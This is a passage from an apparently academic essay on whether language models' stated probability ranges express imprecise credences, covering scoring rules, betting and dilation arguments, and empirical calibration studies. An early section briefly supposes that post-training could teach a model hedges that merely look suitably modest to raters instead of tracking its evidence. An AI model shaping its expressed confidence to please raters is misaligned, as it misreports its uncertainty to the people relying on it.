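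Developers' written policies, by contrast, call for hedges that reflect real uncertainty. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which Anthropic uses in training its Claude models, asks Claude to acknowledge uncertainty and to avoid "conveying beliefs with more or less confidence than it actually has". It also condemns what it calls epistemic cowardice, which means being deliberately vague to avoid controversy or placate someone. The policy doesn't specify what a model's uncertainty consists of, so a model could comply by giving either a range that reported an imprecise credence or a number that reported a precise one.

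The February 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec also included the guideline "Express uncertainty", as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI links the amount of qualification partly to the type of question. The approved reply to whether the wealthy should pay more tax gives arguments on both sides, while the approved reply to whether tall people should be allowed to play sports is a plain yes. Answering the second question with a reply that begins "This is a complex question" is a violation.

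A model trained under these pressures might learn to hedge when its evidence is weak, but it might also learn which subjects call for caution, which call for confidence, and what a suitably modest answer looks like. A rater who reads "30 to 60 percent" can judge whether it sounds reasonable but usually can't check whether the range is the right width. If raters do dislike hedged answers, though, the hedges that survive post-training need an explanation. One possible explanation, which favors the opposing view, is that they reflect something the network represents about its evidence.

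### Why an honest range is harder to reward than an honest number

When a forecaster reports a single probability, a strictly proper scoring rule such as the Brier score gives her the best expected score only if she reports her actual credence. The Brier penalty for a report of x is (1 − x)² if the event happens and x² if it doesn't. If her credence is p, her expected penalty is p(1 − x)² + (1 − p)x², which simplifies to (x − p)² + p(1 − p). The second term doesn't depend on her report, so her expected penalty is lowest when x = p, and any other report raises it by (x − p)².

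The same rule can be used to train a model. If a model can't distinguish between a large group of companies, and 45 percent of them survive, its total penalty is lowest when it reports 0.45 for each. Training can therefore push a model towards an accurate number even if the model never had a credence to report. Lin and colleagues describe reinforcement learning with this kind of reward as more principled than their own method, which they chose partly because it was easier to run. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite two 2025 projects, by Leng and colleagues and by Xiao and colleagues, that try to repair calibration by changing the reward model or the fine-tuning.

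Now suppose an agent has an imprecise credence about the company's survival, and its credal set contains every probability from 0.30 to 0.60. The agent must report one number, and it cautiously picks the one with the smallest worst-case expected penalty.

| Report | Expected penalty if p = 0.30 | Expected penalty if p = 0.60 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.210 | 0.330 | 0.330 |
| 0.45 | 0.233 | 0.263 | 0.263 |
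| 0.50 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| 0.60 | 0.300 | 0.240 | 0.300 |

The agent reports exactly 0.50. That report brings a penalty of 0.25 whether the company survives or fails, so the expected penalty is 0.25 under every member of the set. A lower report would raise the expected penalty above 0.25 under the member that gives 0.60, and a higher report would do so under the member that gives 0.30. The agent therefore reports 0.50 even though the middle of its range is 0.45. Under this score, an agent whose set ran from 0 to 1 would also report 0.50, as would one whose set ran from 0.49 to 0.51, so the report doesn't reveal the range.

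Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Elicitation for sets of probabilities and distributions*, prove in general that a cautious agent of this kind, scored by the Brier rule, reports 0.50 if its range includes 0.50 and otherwise reports the endpoint nearest 0.50. They also describe another strictly proper rule under which the neutral report is about 0.577. An agent with the range from 0.30 to 0.60 would report 0.50 under the Brier rule and 0.577 under the other, so even the single number it gives depends on the scoring rule.

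A less cautious agent might follow Levi and accept any report that is best under some member of its credal set. Schervish and colleagues show that the complete list of reports such an agent finds acceptable is exactly that set. But training rewards one reply at a time, and a single acceptable reply, such as 0.37, doesn't show how wide the set is. Repeating the question might produce numbers from 0.30 to 0.60, but random sampling from a model with no credence at all might produce the same range.

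Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane's 2012 theorem rules out a strictly proper score for ranges, which would otherwise seem the natural solution. According to Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler, such a score would have to depend only on the report and what happens, give similar penalties to similar reports, and express each penalty as a single number. It would also have to make a believer's honest report her only rational one.

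These demands conflict. Suppose two different ranges received the same penalty if the company survives. If it fails, one of them, say the first, would receive a penalty no higher than the second's. Someone whose honest range was the second could then report the first without ever receiving a higher penalty, so honesty would no longer be her only rational choice. Every range therefore needs its own penalty for survival. But a range has two endpoints that can move separately, so the possible ranges fill a two-dimensional region, while each penalty is a single number. No continuous rule can assign a different number to every point in such a region.

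Philosophers disagree about which demand to drop. Joyce would give up the single-number score. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler would let a believer regard some other states of belief as no worse than her own. They report that Richard Pettigrew and Hannes Leitgeb preferred to reject imprecise credences. None of these options helps someone who wants to train a model to give honest ranges. Standard training methods need a single number as the reward, and if an honest range earns no more than some dishonest ones, the reward won't train the model to choose the honest range over those.

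Singh, Chau and Muandet (2025), in *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts*, propose a way round the theorem. They add a decision-maker who acts on the forecast and pays the forecaster a share of the result. The decision-maker needs a rule for turning a range into a choice, such as giving equal weight to both ends. If the forecaster knows the rule in advance, she has no incentive to report the range's width honestly. With equal weights, "30 to 60 percent", "20 to 70 percent" and "45 percent" all come to 0.45 and earn the same reward. So the decision-maker announces only how likely each possible weighting is, and draws one at random after hearing the forecast.

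A simplified version with the Brier score shows how this restores the incentive. Suppose the weight on the upper end is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1, and the forecaster applies the same random weight to her own set when she works out her expected penalty. If her set runs from 0.30 to 0.60 and she reports it honestly, the scored number always matches the number she gets from her set. If she reports 0.45 instead, the two match only when the weight is exactly one half, and her expected penalty is 0.0075 higher on average. A forecaster with a precise credence of 0.45 would do best to report 0.45 alone.

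Singh and colleagues prove that their scheme rewards honesty under certain conditions. Every possible weighting must have some chance of being selected. The decision-maker must have exactly one best action for each precise probability. The forecaster must use the announced weightings to settle her own indecision, and she must care about the payment. Singh and colleagues leave applications to machine learning for future work.

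The condition about settling indecision is a serious obstacle to training a model this way. The forecaster prefers her honest range because she evaluates it with her own credal set. A training algorithm instead evaluates reports by what happens to the companies. If 45 percent of similar companies survive, the report "45 percent" gets the lowest average penalty, and a model that says "30 to 60 percent" gets the extra 0.0075. So in the simplified version, the rule would reward an agent that already had an imprecise credence for reporting it, but training on outcomes would teach a model to give single numbers.

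### A capacity that no reward created

Models' ranges could still reflect imprecise credence. People don't learn to give ranges from strictly proper scores either, yet fewer people in the dementia survey were imprecise once they assumed facts they had been missing. If a capacity for imprecise credence came from elsewhere, post-training would only need to leave it intact.

Models may learn to track their own errors in the first stage of training, next-word prediction. Lin and colleagues found some support for this idea, though only for single-number probabilities. When they put 50 worked examples in the prompt and did no further training, GPT-3 was almost as well calibrated as after training on 10,000. Fifty examples could hardly have created the ability, so much of it was probably there already. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues' finding that models were better calibrated before post-training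 also supports this idea.

This reply limits what the impossibility results can show. They rule out one way of getting honest ranges, but they are not evidence that a model lacks imprecise credences. Because of them, though, defenders of the set view can't argue, as one can for single numbers, that training rewarded accuracy and so probably produced it. Any case for taking the width seriously has to rest on how the width behaves, which is where an interpretationist would look anyway.

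### Round numbers and sensitive wording

If ranges are learned ways of talking, a model should use the same few for unrelated questions. The endpoints should mostly be multiples of 5 or 10, as they are in human speech. Round endpoints alone are weak evidence, because people also round when they report an imprecise credence or loosely report a precise one. It would be stronger evidence if a model gave "30 to 60 percent" equally often for questions about young companies, football matches and medical treatments, however much it knew about each.

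If the ranges are stock phrases, they should also break the rule that the ranges for survival and closure mirror each other. A model that has learned to say "30 to 60 percent" about an uncertain business may give that range for both, even though a 30 to 60 percent chance of survival implies a 40 to 70 percent chance of closure.

If ranges are learned ways of talking, their width should depend more on wording than on evidence. A model might give a wider range when a question is formal than when it is casual, and a wider range for a medical question than for a sporting one with equally good evidence. The width might also change if the estimate is presented as the user's instead of the model's. But the model might give nearly the same range after ten tosses of a coin as after 1,000.

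A model with a more sophisticated habit could also pass that last test. Human writers give narrower ranges when they mention large samples, so a model might have learned to pair "1,000 tosses" with a narrow range. To rule this out, a researcher would have to change the evidence without changing the cues, for instance by giving the model the raw results and letting it work out how much evidence they provide.

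## The view that a single precise credence lies behind the range

On the precise view, a model that gives a company a "30 to 60 percent" chance of survival has one credence, perhaps 0.45, and reports it loosely. Two well-known arguments aim to show that a perfectly rational believer has only precise credences. If they succeed, Lewis's principle of Charity favours the precise view, because an observer who follows the principle attributes to a system the beliefs it ought to have.

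### Two bets that guarantee a profit

Elga imagines that someone offers a person two bets on tomorrow's rain, one straight after the other.

| Choice | If it rains | If it stays dry |
|---|---|---|
| Bet A | lose $10 | win $15 |
| Bet B | win $15 | lose $10 |
| Both bets | win $5 | win $5 |
| Neither bet | $0 | $0 |

She knows in advance that both bets are coming, cares only about money, and learns nothing about the weather between the bets. She doesn't have to take both, and if she is nearly certain of rain, bet B alone is more attractive. But taking both beats refusing both whatever the weather, so Elga thinks no perfectly rational person would refuse both.

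Someone with a precise credence p in rain will never reject both bets. Bet A has an expected value of 15 − 25p dollars, which is positive if p is below 0.60. Bet B has an expected value of 25p − 10 dollars, which is positive if p is above 0.40. Every p meets at least one of these conditions.

Now suppose her credence runs from 0.10 to 0.80. Bet A is worth between −$5 and $12.50, and bet B between −$7.50 and $10. If she may choose any option that is best under some member of her credal set, she may refuse bet A because of the member at 0.80 and then refuse bet B because of the member at 0.10, passing up a certain $5. Levi accepted this consequence of his theory.

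Narrowing the range doesn't remove the problem. Elga points out that a suitable pair of bets exists for any imprecise credence. For the range from 0.30 to 0.60, one bet could lose $9 if the company survives and win $11 if it closes, and the other could win $11 if it survives and lose $9 if it closes. The first is worth between −$1 and $5, the second between −$3 and $3, and the two together guarantee $2.

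Elga considers and rejects several rules that would stop her from refusing both bets. One is to bet as if her credence were 0.45, the midpoint of her range. A ticket that pays $100 if it rains would then be worth exactly $45 to her, which is odd if her evidence is too poor to fix an exact credence. Under another rule, refusing bet A would narrow her credence to between 0.60 and 0.80, so she would then accept bet B. By the same reasoning, putting on a rain poncho instead of a suede jacket would make her confident of rain, even though she had learned nothing about the weather.

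She might instead treat her refusal of bet A as committing her to bet B. Elga compares her with someone who was never offered bet A. Both have the same credences and the same money at stake when they consider bet B, so he thinks rationality can't require different choices from them.

Sahlin and Weirich's *Unsharp sharpness* defends choosing the option with the highest minimum expected value, a rule that does better than Elga first allowed. Suppose the woman follows this rule and, when deciding on bet A, considers what she will then do about bet B. If she has taken bet A, adding bet B gives her a certain $5, while stopping there has a minimum expected value of −$5, so she will add it. If she has refused bet A, bet B has a minimum expected value of −$7.50, so she will refuse that too. Taking bet A therefore leads to $5 and refusing it leads to $0, so she takes both. According to the Stanford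 Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Elga has acknowledged that a rule of this kind forbids refusing both bets, though critics think it leads to strange choices in other problems.

Other defenders of imprecise credence deny that the woman must accept a bet, or that Elga's argument applies to her. Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, argue that people with imprecise credences can make reasonable sequences of decisions, and defend rules that permit refusing both bets. Roberts (2013), in *Fuzzy Credence as Vague Credence*, argues that the problem doesn't arise if imprecise credence is a form of vagueness. The encyclopedia also questions the inference from how people should choose to what they should believe. People often can't rank two very different goods, and this causes similar trouble over a series of choices, but few would conclude that all goods must be comparable.

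Even if Elga is right about perfectly rational agents, a language model may not be one. A model that refused both bets might have an imprecise credence and be irrational by Elga's standard, or it might have a precise credence and distrust the offer. *Shady gambles*, a 2008 blog post whose author rejects imprecise credences, attributes people's reluctance to bet to this kind of distrust, because someone with no evidence about a claim is vulnerable to dealers who know more. Before treating a refusal as a sign of imprecise credence, a researcher would have to make clear to the model that whoever offers the bets has no extra information.

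### When new information widens a belief

The second argument comes from the philosopher Roger White. Suppose a woman knows nothing about a company, and her credence that it survived runs from 0 to 1. Her friend, who knows what happened, paints over both faces of a fair coin and writes "survived" on one side and "closed" on the other, with the true word on the heads side. The friend tosses the coin and it lands with "survived" facing up. How confident should the woman be that it landed heads?

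Before the toss, her credence in heads was exactly 0.5. Now she knows that the coin landed heads if and only if the company survived. If a member of her credal set gives survival a probability of s, then it gave a prior probability of s/2 to the coin landing heads with "survived" facing up, and (1 − s)/2 to it landing tails with "survived" facing up. These add up to one half, so the probability of heads, given what she has seen, is s. Since s ranges from 0 to 1 across her credal set, her credence in heads now does too.

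If "closed" had come up, the probability of heads would have been 1 − s, which also runs from 0 to 1. So the toss turns a precise credence into the widest possible range whichever word she sees. This effect is called dilation.

White thinks this shows that something is wrong with imprecise credence. The word on the coin seems to give her no information about heads, because she has no idea whether the company survived. The result also appears to conflict with the philosopher Bas van Fraassen's Reflection Principle, which requires a person's present credence to match what she expects it to be later. She knows that her credence in heads will soon range from 0 to 1, so it seemingly should already. A person with precise credences doesn't have this problem. If her credence in survival is 0.45, her credence in heads will become 0.45 or 0.55 with equal probability, and the average is 0.5.

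Joyce and others reply that the range doesn't show how each member of the credal set changes. The member that gives survival 0.90 moves to 0.90 for heads if "survived" comes up and to 0.10 if "closed" does. Each member's present credence is the average of its possible future ones, as Reflection requires. The two outcomes produce the same range for heads but different credal sets, so the woman's state of belief depends on which one comes up.

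Topey, in *Coin flips, credences, and the Reflection Principle*, argues that this reply fails because Joyce's account leads to inconsistent beliefs when combined with Reflection. He concludes that the account's defenders must either find a compelling reason to reject Reflection or accept that the rational credences in White's case are precise. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Casey Hart and Michael Titelbaum instead attribute the problem to the type of evidence, because learning that two claims are either both true or both false has surprising effects even on precise credences.

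Dilation also provides a test for language models. If a model has given a company a 30 to 60 percent chance of survival, a researcher could describe the painted coin to it and ask for the probability of heads. On the set view, the model should give 50 percent before the toss, 30 to 60 percent if "survived" comes up and 40 to 70 percent if "closed" does. A model whose ranges are only a habit of speech would probably still answer 50 percent, as most accounts of fair coins do, unless it recognised White's puzzle from its training. But the test wouldn't easily distinguish the set view from the precise view, because a model that loosely reported a credence of 0.45 in survival could report the same credence in heads just as loosely.

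### What a precise believer could mean by a range

A person with a precise credence may still have a good reason to give two numbers. For example, the range may describe the resilience of her credence, meaning how little new evidence would change it.

The person described earlier, who spreads her credence evenly over an untested coin's possible chances of heads, has a credence of 0.5 that the next toss will land heads. If she sees ten tosses with k heads, her credence in heads on the next toss will be (k + 1)/12. She now thinks every k from 0 to 10 is equally likely, so she is about 82 percent confident that her credence will end up between 0.17 and 0.83. For a coin that has already landed heads in 500 of 1,000 tosses, ten more tosses can't move her credence outside the range from 0.495 to 0.505. She could sensibly say "17 to 83 percent" about the first coin and "50 percent" about the second.

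This makes the precise view harder to distinguish from the set view, because both can explain why ranges narrow as evidence accumulates. One difference is that a range based on resilience depends on how much new evidence the speaker has in mind. A single toss of the untested coin would move her credence to one third or two thirds, so she might say "33 to 67 percent" if she is thinking of one toss. An imprecise credence about the next toss doesn't depend on which further tosses she imagines.

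A researcher could therefore ask a model for a range, then ask separately how far its estimate might move if it saw the company's latest accounts, and how far if it saw a full audit. If the original range regularly matched one of these forecasts, that would support the resilience reading. A model might also be predicting where its estimate would settle if it thought for longer, without any new evidence about the company.

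Resilience can't explain everything that a credal set can. A person who assigns 0.5 to heads for both coins expects the same return from a $100 bet on either, even if one credence is less resilient than the other. The standard theory of expected value therefore gives her no reason to prefer betting on the tested coin. The encyclopedia notes that a theory could give more weight to resilient credences, but it would depart from the standard theory as much as credal sets do.

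A range might also describe how much a model's answers vary from one attempt to the next. If a model gave mostly numbers between 0.30 and 0.60 when asked the same question 100 times, "30 to 60 percent" would be an accurate summary of its answers. But a model that answers once has no access to the other 99 replies, so it would need some internal information about its own variability. A researcher could look for that information by comparing the widths of the model's stated ranges with the measured spread of its single-number answers across many questions. The temperature would have to stay fixed, because a model normally has no information about changes to it.

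### One number behind sixteen answers

The most direct evidence for the precise view comes from Smolin and Wilder, who tested nine models, from the small Gemma 3 4B to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra. In the medical domain, each case was a short profile from a US health survey, such as that of a 70-year-old man without diabetes or high blood pressure. In the Werewolf domain, each case was a game transcript as one player saw it, and the question was whether another player was secretly a werewolf. In the scientific domain, each case contained the materials for two versions of a survey experiment, and the question was which version would produce the higher average response.

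The sixteen prompts for each case fell into a few types. For kidney disease, they looked like this:

| Type of prompt | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical probability | 1 | Estimate the probability that the patient has the disease |
| Choice among five answers | 2 | Choose from "very unlikely" to "very likely", or pick a probability band |
| Plain decision | 1 | Recommend screening or not |
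| Decision with a threshold | 4 | Screen if the probability is at least 20 percent |
| Decision with costs | 4 | Missing a sick patient is four times as bad as screening a healthy one |
| Bet | 4 | Win 4 points if the patient has the disease, lose 1 point if not |

The last three examples are the same problem in different words. Anyone who wants the best expected result should say yes to all three if the probability of disease is above 20 percent and no to all three if it is below. The other versions used thresholds of 5, 10 and 33.3 percent, with matching costs and odds.

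In Smolin and Wilder's statistical model, a hidden number, z, lies behind the replies to each case. The stated probability equals z on average, with some random scatter, and the chance of a "yes" to any decision rises with z. They fitted the model separately for each language model in each domain, then tested it on the 20% of cases they had set aside. They inferred z from the three probability judgments to predict the thirteen decisions, then inferred it from the decisions to predict the judgments.

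For highly capable models, z explained 60 to 90 percent of the variation in the replies being predicted, and much less for weaker models. The strongest models were also predictable in situations not used for fitting. Smolin and Wilder fitted the statistical model to two of the three matched types of decision and predicted the third, or fitted it to two domains and predicted the other. They measured success by AUROC, the chance that a score ranks a randomly chosen "yes" above a randomly chosen "no", where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For the most capable models, AUROC was close to 1 even when both the domain and the type of decision were new.

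For the best models, Smolin and Wilder found that the stated probability alone had over 90 percent of the above-chance predictive power of all the other replies combined. This is what one would expect if a precise credence produced both the stated number and the decisions. For weak models, the stated probability was much less predictive.

Weaker models also showed framing effects, in which the wording of a problem changes the decision although the stakes stay the same. They often needed a higher z to accept a bet than to make an equivalent decision that was worded differently. These effects were largely absent in the strongest models, which also came closest to acting at the thresholds in their instructions. Smolin and Wilder conclude that even the weaker models can usefully be described as having degrees of belief, but that these are not necessarily probabilities.

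Smolin and Wilder tried a second hidden number that could influence every decision in all 27 combinations of model and domain, but it made no detectable difference. Allowing a more flexible relation between a single hidden number, z, and the replies didn't help either.

### Could a credal set have produced the same answers?

These results show that a single number summarizes capable models' behavior on such tasks well. They are weaker evidence that the answers don't come from a credal set, because a credal set could have produced many of the same answers.

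No prompt asked for a range. The closest one offered five probability bands, such as "13.02% to less than 29.72%" for kidney disease, and asked which band contained the probability, so a model whose credence covered several bands could not report that. Even if one number accurately predicts a model's replies, its credence could still be a range. For example, if a model's credence runs from 0.05 to 0.15 for one patient and from 0.20 to 0.40 for another, any single number from each range will put the patients in the right order.

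The bets also all paid out only if the event happened. Suppose a cautious agent's credence that a patient has kidney disease runs from 0.12 to 0.30, and it accepts a bet only if the expected profit is positive under every credence in its credal set. It will accept the bets that pay 19 or 9 points and refuse those that pay 4 or 2. An agent with a precise credence of 0.12 will make the same choices.

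The precise agent and the cautious agent would respond differently to a bet against the disease that won 1 point if the patient was healthy and lost 4 if the patient was sick. The precise agent would accept, expecting to gain 0.4 points. The cautious agent would refuse, because the probability of 0.30 in its set gives an expected loss of 0.5 points. It would then have refused both sides of a bet at the same odds, which is the behaviour that most clearly suggests an imprecise credence. Smolin and Wilder's prompts did not give any model the chance to do this.

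The framing results give some evidence about caution. Asked for a single probability, the cautious agent might say 0.20, from the middle of its range, but it would bet as if the probability were 0.12. It would therefore seem to need a higher probability for bets than for other decisions, as the weaker models often did. Smolin and Wilder note that risk aversion could also explain this. Since the strongest models showed little of the effect, they probably weren't betting cautiously from wide ranges, though they could have had ranges and bet according to the midpoints.

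The test with two hidden numbers has a similar limit. The formula for each decision added the second number to the first as a separate term, so increasing it could only shift the chance of a "yes" in the same direction in every case. The test could have revealed a cautious agent, for whom a wider range always makes a bet less attractive, if the widths differed enough between cases.

It would have been much worse at detecting an agent of the kind Levi describes. Suppose such an agent must say "yes" to screening any patient whose probability of disease is at least 20 percent, and two patients have ranges centred on 10 and 30 percent. If the ranges are narrow, the agent will reliably say "no" to the first patient and "yes" to the second. If both ranges are wide enough to include 20 percent, it may give either answer for each patient. Widening the ranges therefore makes a "yes" more likely for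 the first patient and less likely for the second, and a term that pushes both in the same direction can't represent that.

Smolin and Wilder's last experiment bears on the idea that a range describes variation between attempts. They had two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, reason about 30 cases in each domain without asking them for a number. For each case they sampled five lines of reasoning, then five numerical answers from each line. On average, about half of the variation in a model's answers to the same case came from differences between the lines of reasoning. If the answers to a case had a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, for example, the lines of reasoning alone would account for one of about 7. The other half isn't purely noise in reporting a number, because the final prompt also asked the models to reason before they answered.

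In a follow-up with 20 lines of reasoning per case, replies that shared a line of reasoning usually predicted one another better than replies that didn't, although replies from different lines still had much in common. So a model may have no settled credence in a claim before it starts to reason, and reach a fairly definite one by the end. The precise view could then be right about a model partway through a conversation even if no single number described that model across all its conversations. A range stated at the start might be a forecast of where the reasoning would lead. To check that, a researcher would need to measure the size of the variation, not just the share that comes from the reasoning, and compare it with the ranges the model gives before it starts to reason.

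## Whether the width of a range follows the evidence

If a stated range expresses a credal set, it should usually narrow as the model gets more evidence. To test this, a researcher first has to know how much narrowing to expect.

### How fast a range should narrow

Walley's model for repeated trials, often called the imprecise beta model, gives a standard for comparison. After k successes in n trials, its range runs from k/(n + s) to (k + s)/(n + s), so the width is s/(n + s). With s = 2, the width is 0.167 after ten tosses and 0.020 after 100. For a fixed s, the width depends only on the number of tosses. Nine heads in ten give a range of 0.750 to 0.917, which is as wide as the range for five in ten.

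Walley's bounds can be derived from a set of simple learners. Bradley (2022), in *How to be an imprecise impermissivist*, describes a believer who starts with a credence of γ in heads and holds it as firmly as if it rested on λ earlier tosses. After h heads in n tosses, her credence is (γλ + h)/(λ + n). Suppose a credal set contains one such believer for every γ between 0 and 1, all with the same λ. Their credences then range from close to h/(n + λ) to close to (h + λ)/(n + λ). These two values are Walley's bounds, with λ in place of s.

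With a larger s, every probability in the set responds more slowly to evidence, and the width takes s tosses to fall from 1 to one half. According to *Practical Robust Estimators for the Imprecise Dirichlet Model* (2009), Walley suggested a value between 1 and 2. Even 2 may be too low for events that have never happened. *A robust Bayesian approach to modelling epistemic uncertainty in common-cause failure models* (2013), on engineering safety, concludes that with s = 2 the model responds too fast to counts of zero. After 100 trials without a failure, the upper probability of a failure is already below 0.02. Ranges twice as wide as the yardstick are therefore not enough reason to reject the set view.

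The rate of narrowing is more informative, because it barely depends on s. Going from 10 tosses to 100 makes the range 8.5 times narrower if s is 2 and 9.2 times narrower if s is 1. A confidence interval for the coin's bias shrinks much more slowly. Someone with precise credences who started by treating every possible bias as equally likely would be 90 percent confident, after five heads in ten tosses, that the bias was between about 0.27 and 0.73. After 50 heads in 100, the interval would be about 0.42 to 0.58, only 2.8 times narrower. If a model's ranges for the next toss became three times narrower when the evidence grew tenfold, it would most likely be giving intervals for the bias. This wouldn't be conclusive, though, because other credal sets could narrow at other rates.

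The yardstick is also limited to cases where evidence about the chance of success has to come from the trials. Vallinder's *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia* repeats Joyce's example of a coin drawn at random from an urn in which every coin biased towards heads is matched by one equally biased towards tails. Someone who has never seen the coin tossed should still have a credence of exactly 0.5 in heads, because the biases cancel out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes more generally that the narrowness of a range can't be taken as a measure of the weight of evidence.

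### Sets that never narrow

Some credal sets don't narrow, however much evidence comes in. Suppose a coin lands heads either 80 percent or 20 percent of the time, and a person's credal set contains every credence from 0 to 1 in the 80 percent hypothesis. She then sees ten heads in a row. Each head multiplies the odds on that hypothesis by four, so ten heads multiply them by about a million. Even odds become near certainty, but odds of one to a billion become only about one to a thousand, and the set also contains credences that started even lower. The set therefore still covers everything from 0 to 1, and a thousand more heads wouldn't change that. Philosophers call this problem belief inertia.

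The imprecise beta model's range narrows with evidence, even though it also runs from 0 to 1 for the first toss, because none of the model's learners responds very slowly to evidence. Bradley considers a set that includes learners with every possible λ, which controls how slowly they respond. One of them might have a starting credence (γ) of 0.01 and a λ of a million. After 500 heads in 1,000 tosses, its credence in heads has risen only to 0.0105. There are similar learners near every other starting credence, so the range doesn't narrow.

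Walley was untroubled by this. In a passage quoted in the encyclopedia, he calls completely open sets "rather trivial models", suitable for complete ignorance and of little practical use, and says that evidence can still change sets that are nearly open. Rinard holds that a completely open set is never a legitimate state of belief. Vallinder thinks the problem is more widespread. The usual argument for imprecise credence is that a believer should include every probability function that her evidence allows. Those include stubborn functions, so inertia would affect nearly all her beliefs. She can leave out the stubborn functions, but that choice is partly subjective, and she then loses much of her advantage over someone who picks one number.

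Defenders of the set view can use inertia to explain why a model's range fails to narrow. A model that said "0 to 100 percent" after no tosses, after 10 and after 1,000 might have a credal set that more tosses can't narrow. But a model repeating a stock phrase would give the same unchanging answer, so anyone who relies on this explanation gives up width as evidence for the set view.

### Ranges in a letter puzzle and in exam questions

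Yang and colleagues made the most direct study of ranges that models give for their own answers. In their study, a program checks that the lower probabilities a model gives to the candidate answers add up to no more than 1. If the candidates include every possible answer, the upper probabilities should also add up to at least 1. The program doesn't check this, because the score for a whole question doesn't use the upper probabilities.

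For a single answer, the score is the width of its range. For a whole question, the ideal score would be the greatest width for any combination of answers, such as "A or C". The number of combinations doubles with every extra answer, so Yang and colleagues instead use an upper limit on that width that is easy to calculate, 1 minus the sum of the lower probabilities. If a question has four answers with lower probabilities of 0.60, 0.10, 0.05 and 0.05, the score is 0.20.

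The researchers began with a puzzle that let them control two sources of uncertainty separately. GPT-5 mini saw pairs of words and had to work out the rule that turned one into the other. The rule moved each letter 13 places along the alphabet and then moved the last letter to the front, so APPLE became RNCCY. The researchers added noise by putting each letter of the output into lower case with a fixed probability. They ignored case when marking the answers, so many versions of an answer were correct. More examples helped the model find the rule but could not remove the noise.

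With 80 examples in the prompt, they raised the noise from 0 to 0.5. The uncertainty implied by the model's plain verbal confidence rose steadily, but the score from its ranges stayed nearly flat. Then they fixed the noise at 0.25 and varied the number of examples up to 80. With more examples, the model made fewer errors and its range score fell, but its plain confidence did not reflect the improvement.

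They then gave GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro ordinary questions from three datasets. MMLU-Pro contains hard multiple-choice exam questions. MAQA and AmbigQA contain open questions, from which they first selected those with a single right answer. They drew 200 questions from each dataset, ran every test five times, and used AUROC to measure how well each score separated right answers from wrong ones. The table gives the averages.

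| Model and questions | Plain confidence | Confidence after listing four answers | Width of stated range | Spread of five single probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, MMLU-Pro | 0.859 | 0.873 | 0.862 | 0.880 |
| GPT-5, MAQA | 0.758 | 0.767 | 0.771 | 0.775 |
| GPT-5, AmbigQA | 0.776 | 0.767 | 0.771 | 0.793 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, MMLU-Pro | 0.733 | 0.765 | 0.786 | 0.747 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, MAQA | 0.689 | 0.703 | 0.730 | 0.698 |
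| Gemini 2.5 Pro, AmbigQA | 0.669 | 0.670 | 0.713 | 0.598 |

For GPT-5, stated ranges did about as well as plain confidence. The difference of 0.003 on MMLU-Pro is far smaller than the variation between runs, and the ranges did slightly worse on AmbigQA. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the ranges did better on all three sets, by 0.04 to 0.05. The last column uses the gap between the highest and lowest answers when the same model is asked five times for a single probability. This measure worked best for GPT-5, but a model with a precise credence on each attempt could produce that result.

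Yang and colleagues also asked the model to set prices for bets on the answers, with the prices adding up to exactly $1. The spread of these prices across the answers was the best guide to whether a question had several right answers. Multiplying that measure by the range score detected errors on ambiguous questions better than the rival methods did. In another method, they asked the model how plausible each answer was, and how plausible it was that some unlisted answer was right. This did about as well as the ranges on MMLU-Pro but mostly worse on open questions. For the letter puzzle, they also collected single probabilities from three OpenAI models. Disagreement between the three was a much better guide to which answers were correct than their average was.

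Finally, they checked whether the answers Gemini and GPT-5 gave on AmbigQA were the ones with the highest lower probability, as the cautious "maximin" rule recommends. This rule matched the models' answers more often than choosing the highest upper probability, the highest single probability, or the highest average probability across different readings of the question.

### Whether ordinary confidence could explain the results

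When a prompt defines lower and upper probabilities and asks for both, a model will give two numbers whether or not it has an imprecise credence. The program also discards any reply whose lower probabilities add up to more than 1, so we can't learn anything about the model from the fact that the remaining ranges follow this rule.

Widths that predict errors are also weak evidence of imprecise credence. Suppose a model has a precise credence c in its answer and has learned to give a range from c − (1 − c)/2 to c + (1 − c)/2. It gives "85 to 95 percent" when c is 0.90 and "40 to 80 percent" when c is 0.60. The width is always 1 − c. AUROC depends only on how a score ranks the answers, so the widths would earn exactly the same AUROC as the model's plain confidence, and the two figures in each range would contain no more information than c alone.

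The score for whole questions is even more prone to this problem because it ignores the upper probabilities. A model could change its range for an answer from "60 to 65 percent" to "60 to 95 percent" without changing the score. Yang and colleagues used this score when they compared models' answers with a reference distribution, estimated from how often questions and answers occur together in a large body of text. The range score tended to be higher when a model's own distribution was further from the reference, and this link was stronger than the one for plain confidence. This result is useful, but a high score reflects a low sum of lower probabilities, which may just mean that the model is unsure.

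Gemini's improvement over plain confidence could have a mundane explanation. One possibility is that the range prompt helps by making a model consider every candidate answer. When Gemini listed four answers with a single confidence for each, its AUROC on MMLU-Pro rose from 0.733 to 0.765, more than half of the gain that ranges brought. On AmbigQA, though, listing four answers made almost no difference. Another possibility is that ranges help with rounding. If a model gives "95 percent" for dozens of questions, plain confidence can't rank those questions, but a second number might break the ties.

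The letter puzzle is better evidence for the set view. There the ranges behaved differently from plain confidence, so they can't have been just another way of reporting it. They varied with how much the model could still learn and were mostly unaffected by noise it couldn't remove. But a precise believer can make the same distinction. She might have a credence of 0.95 that she has found the rule and a credence of 0.24 that all five letters of the next output will be in capitals. Asked for a range, she might report her confidence in the rule. The extra examples also gave the model more evidence and made its answers more accurate at the same time. And they made the prompt longer, so the model might only have learned to sound surer after a long list. Repeating two examples forty times would test that explanation.

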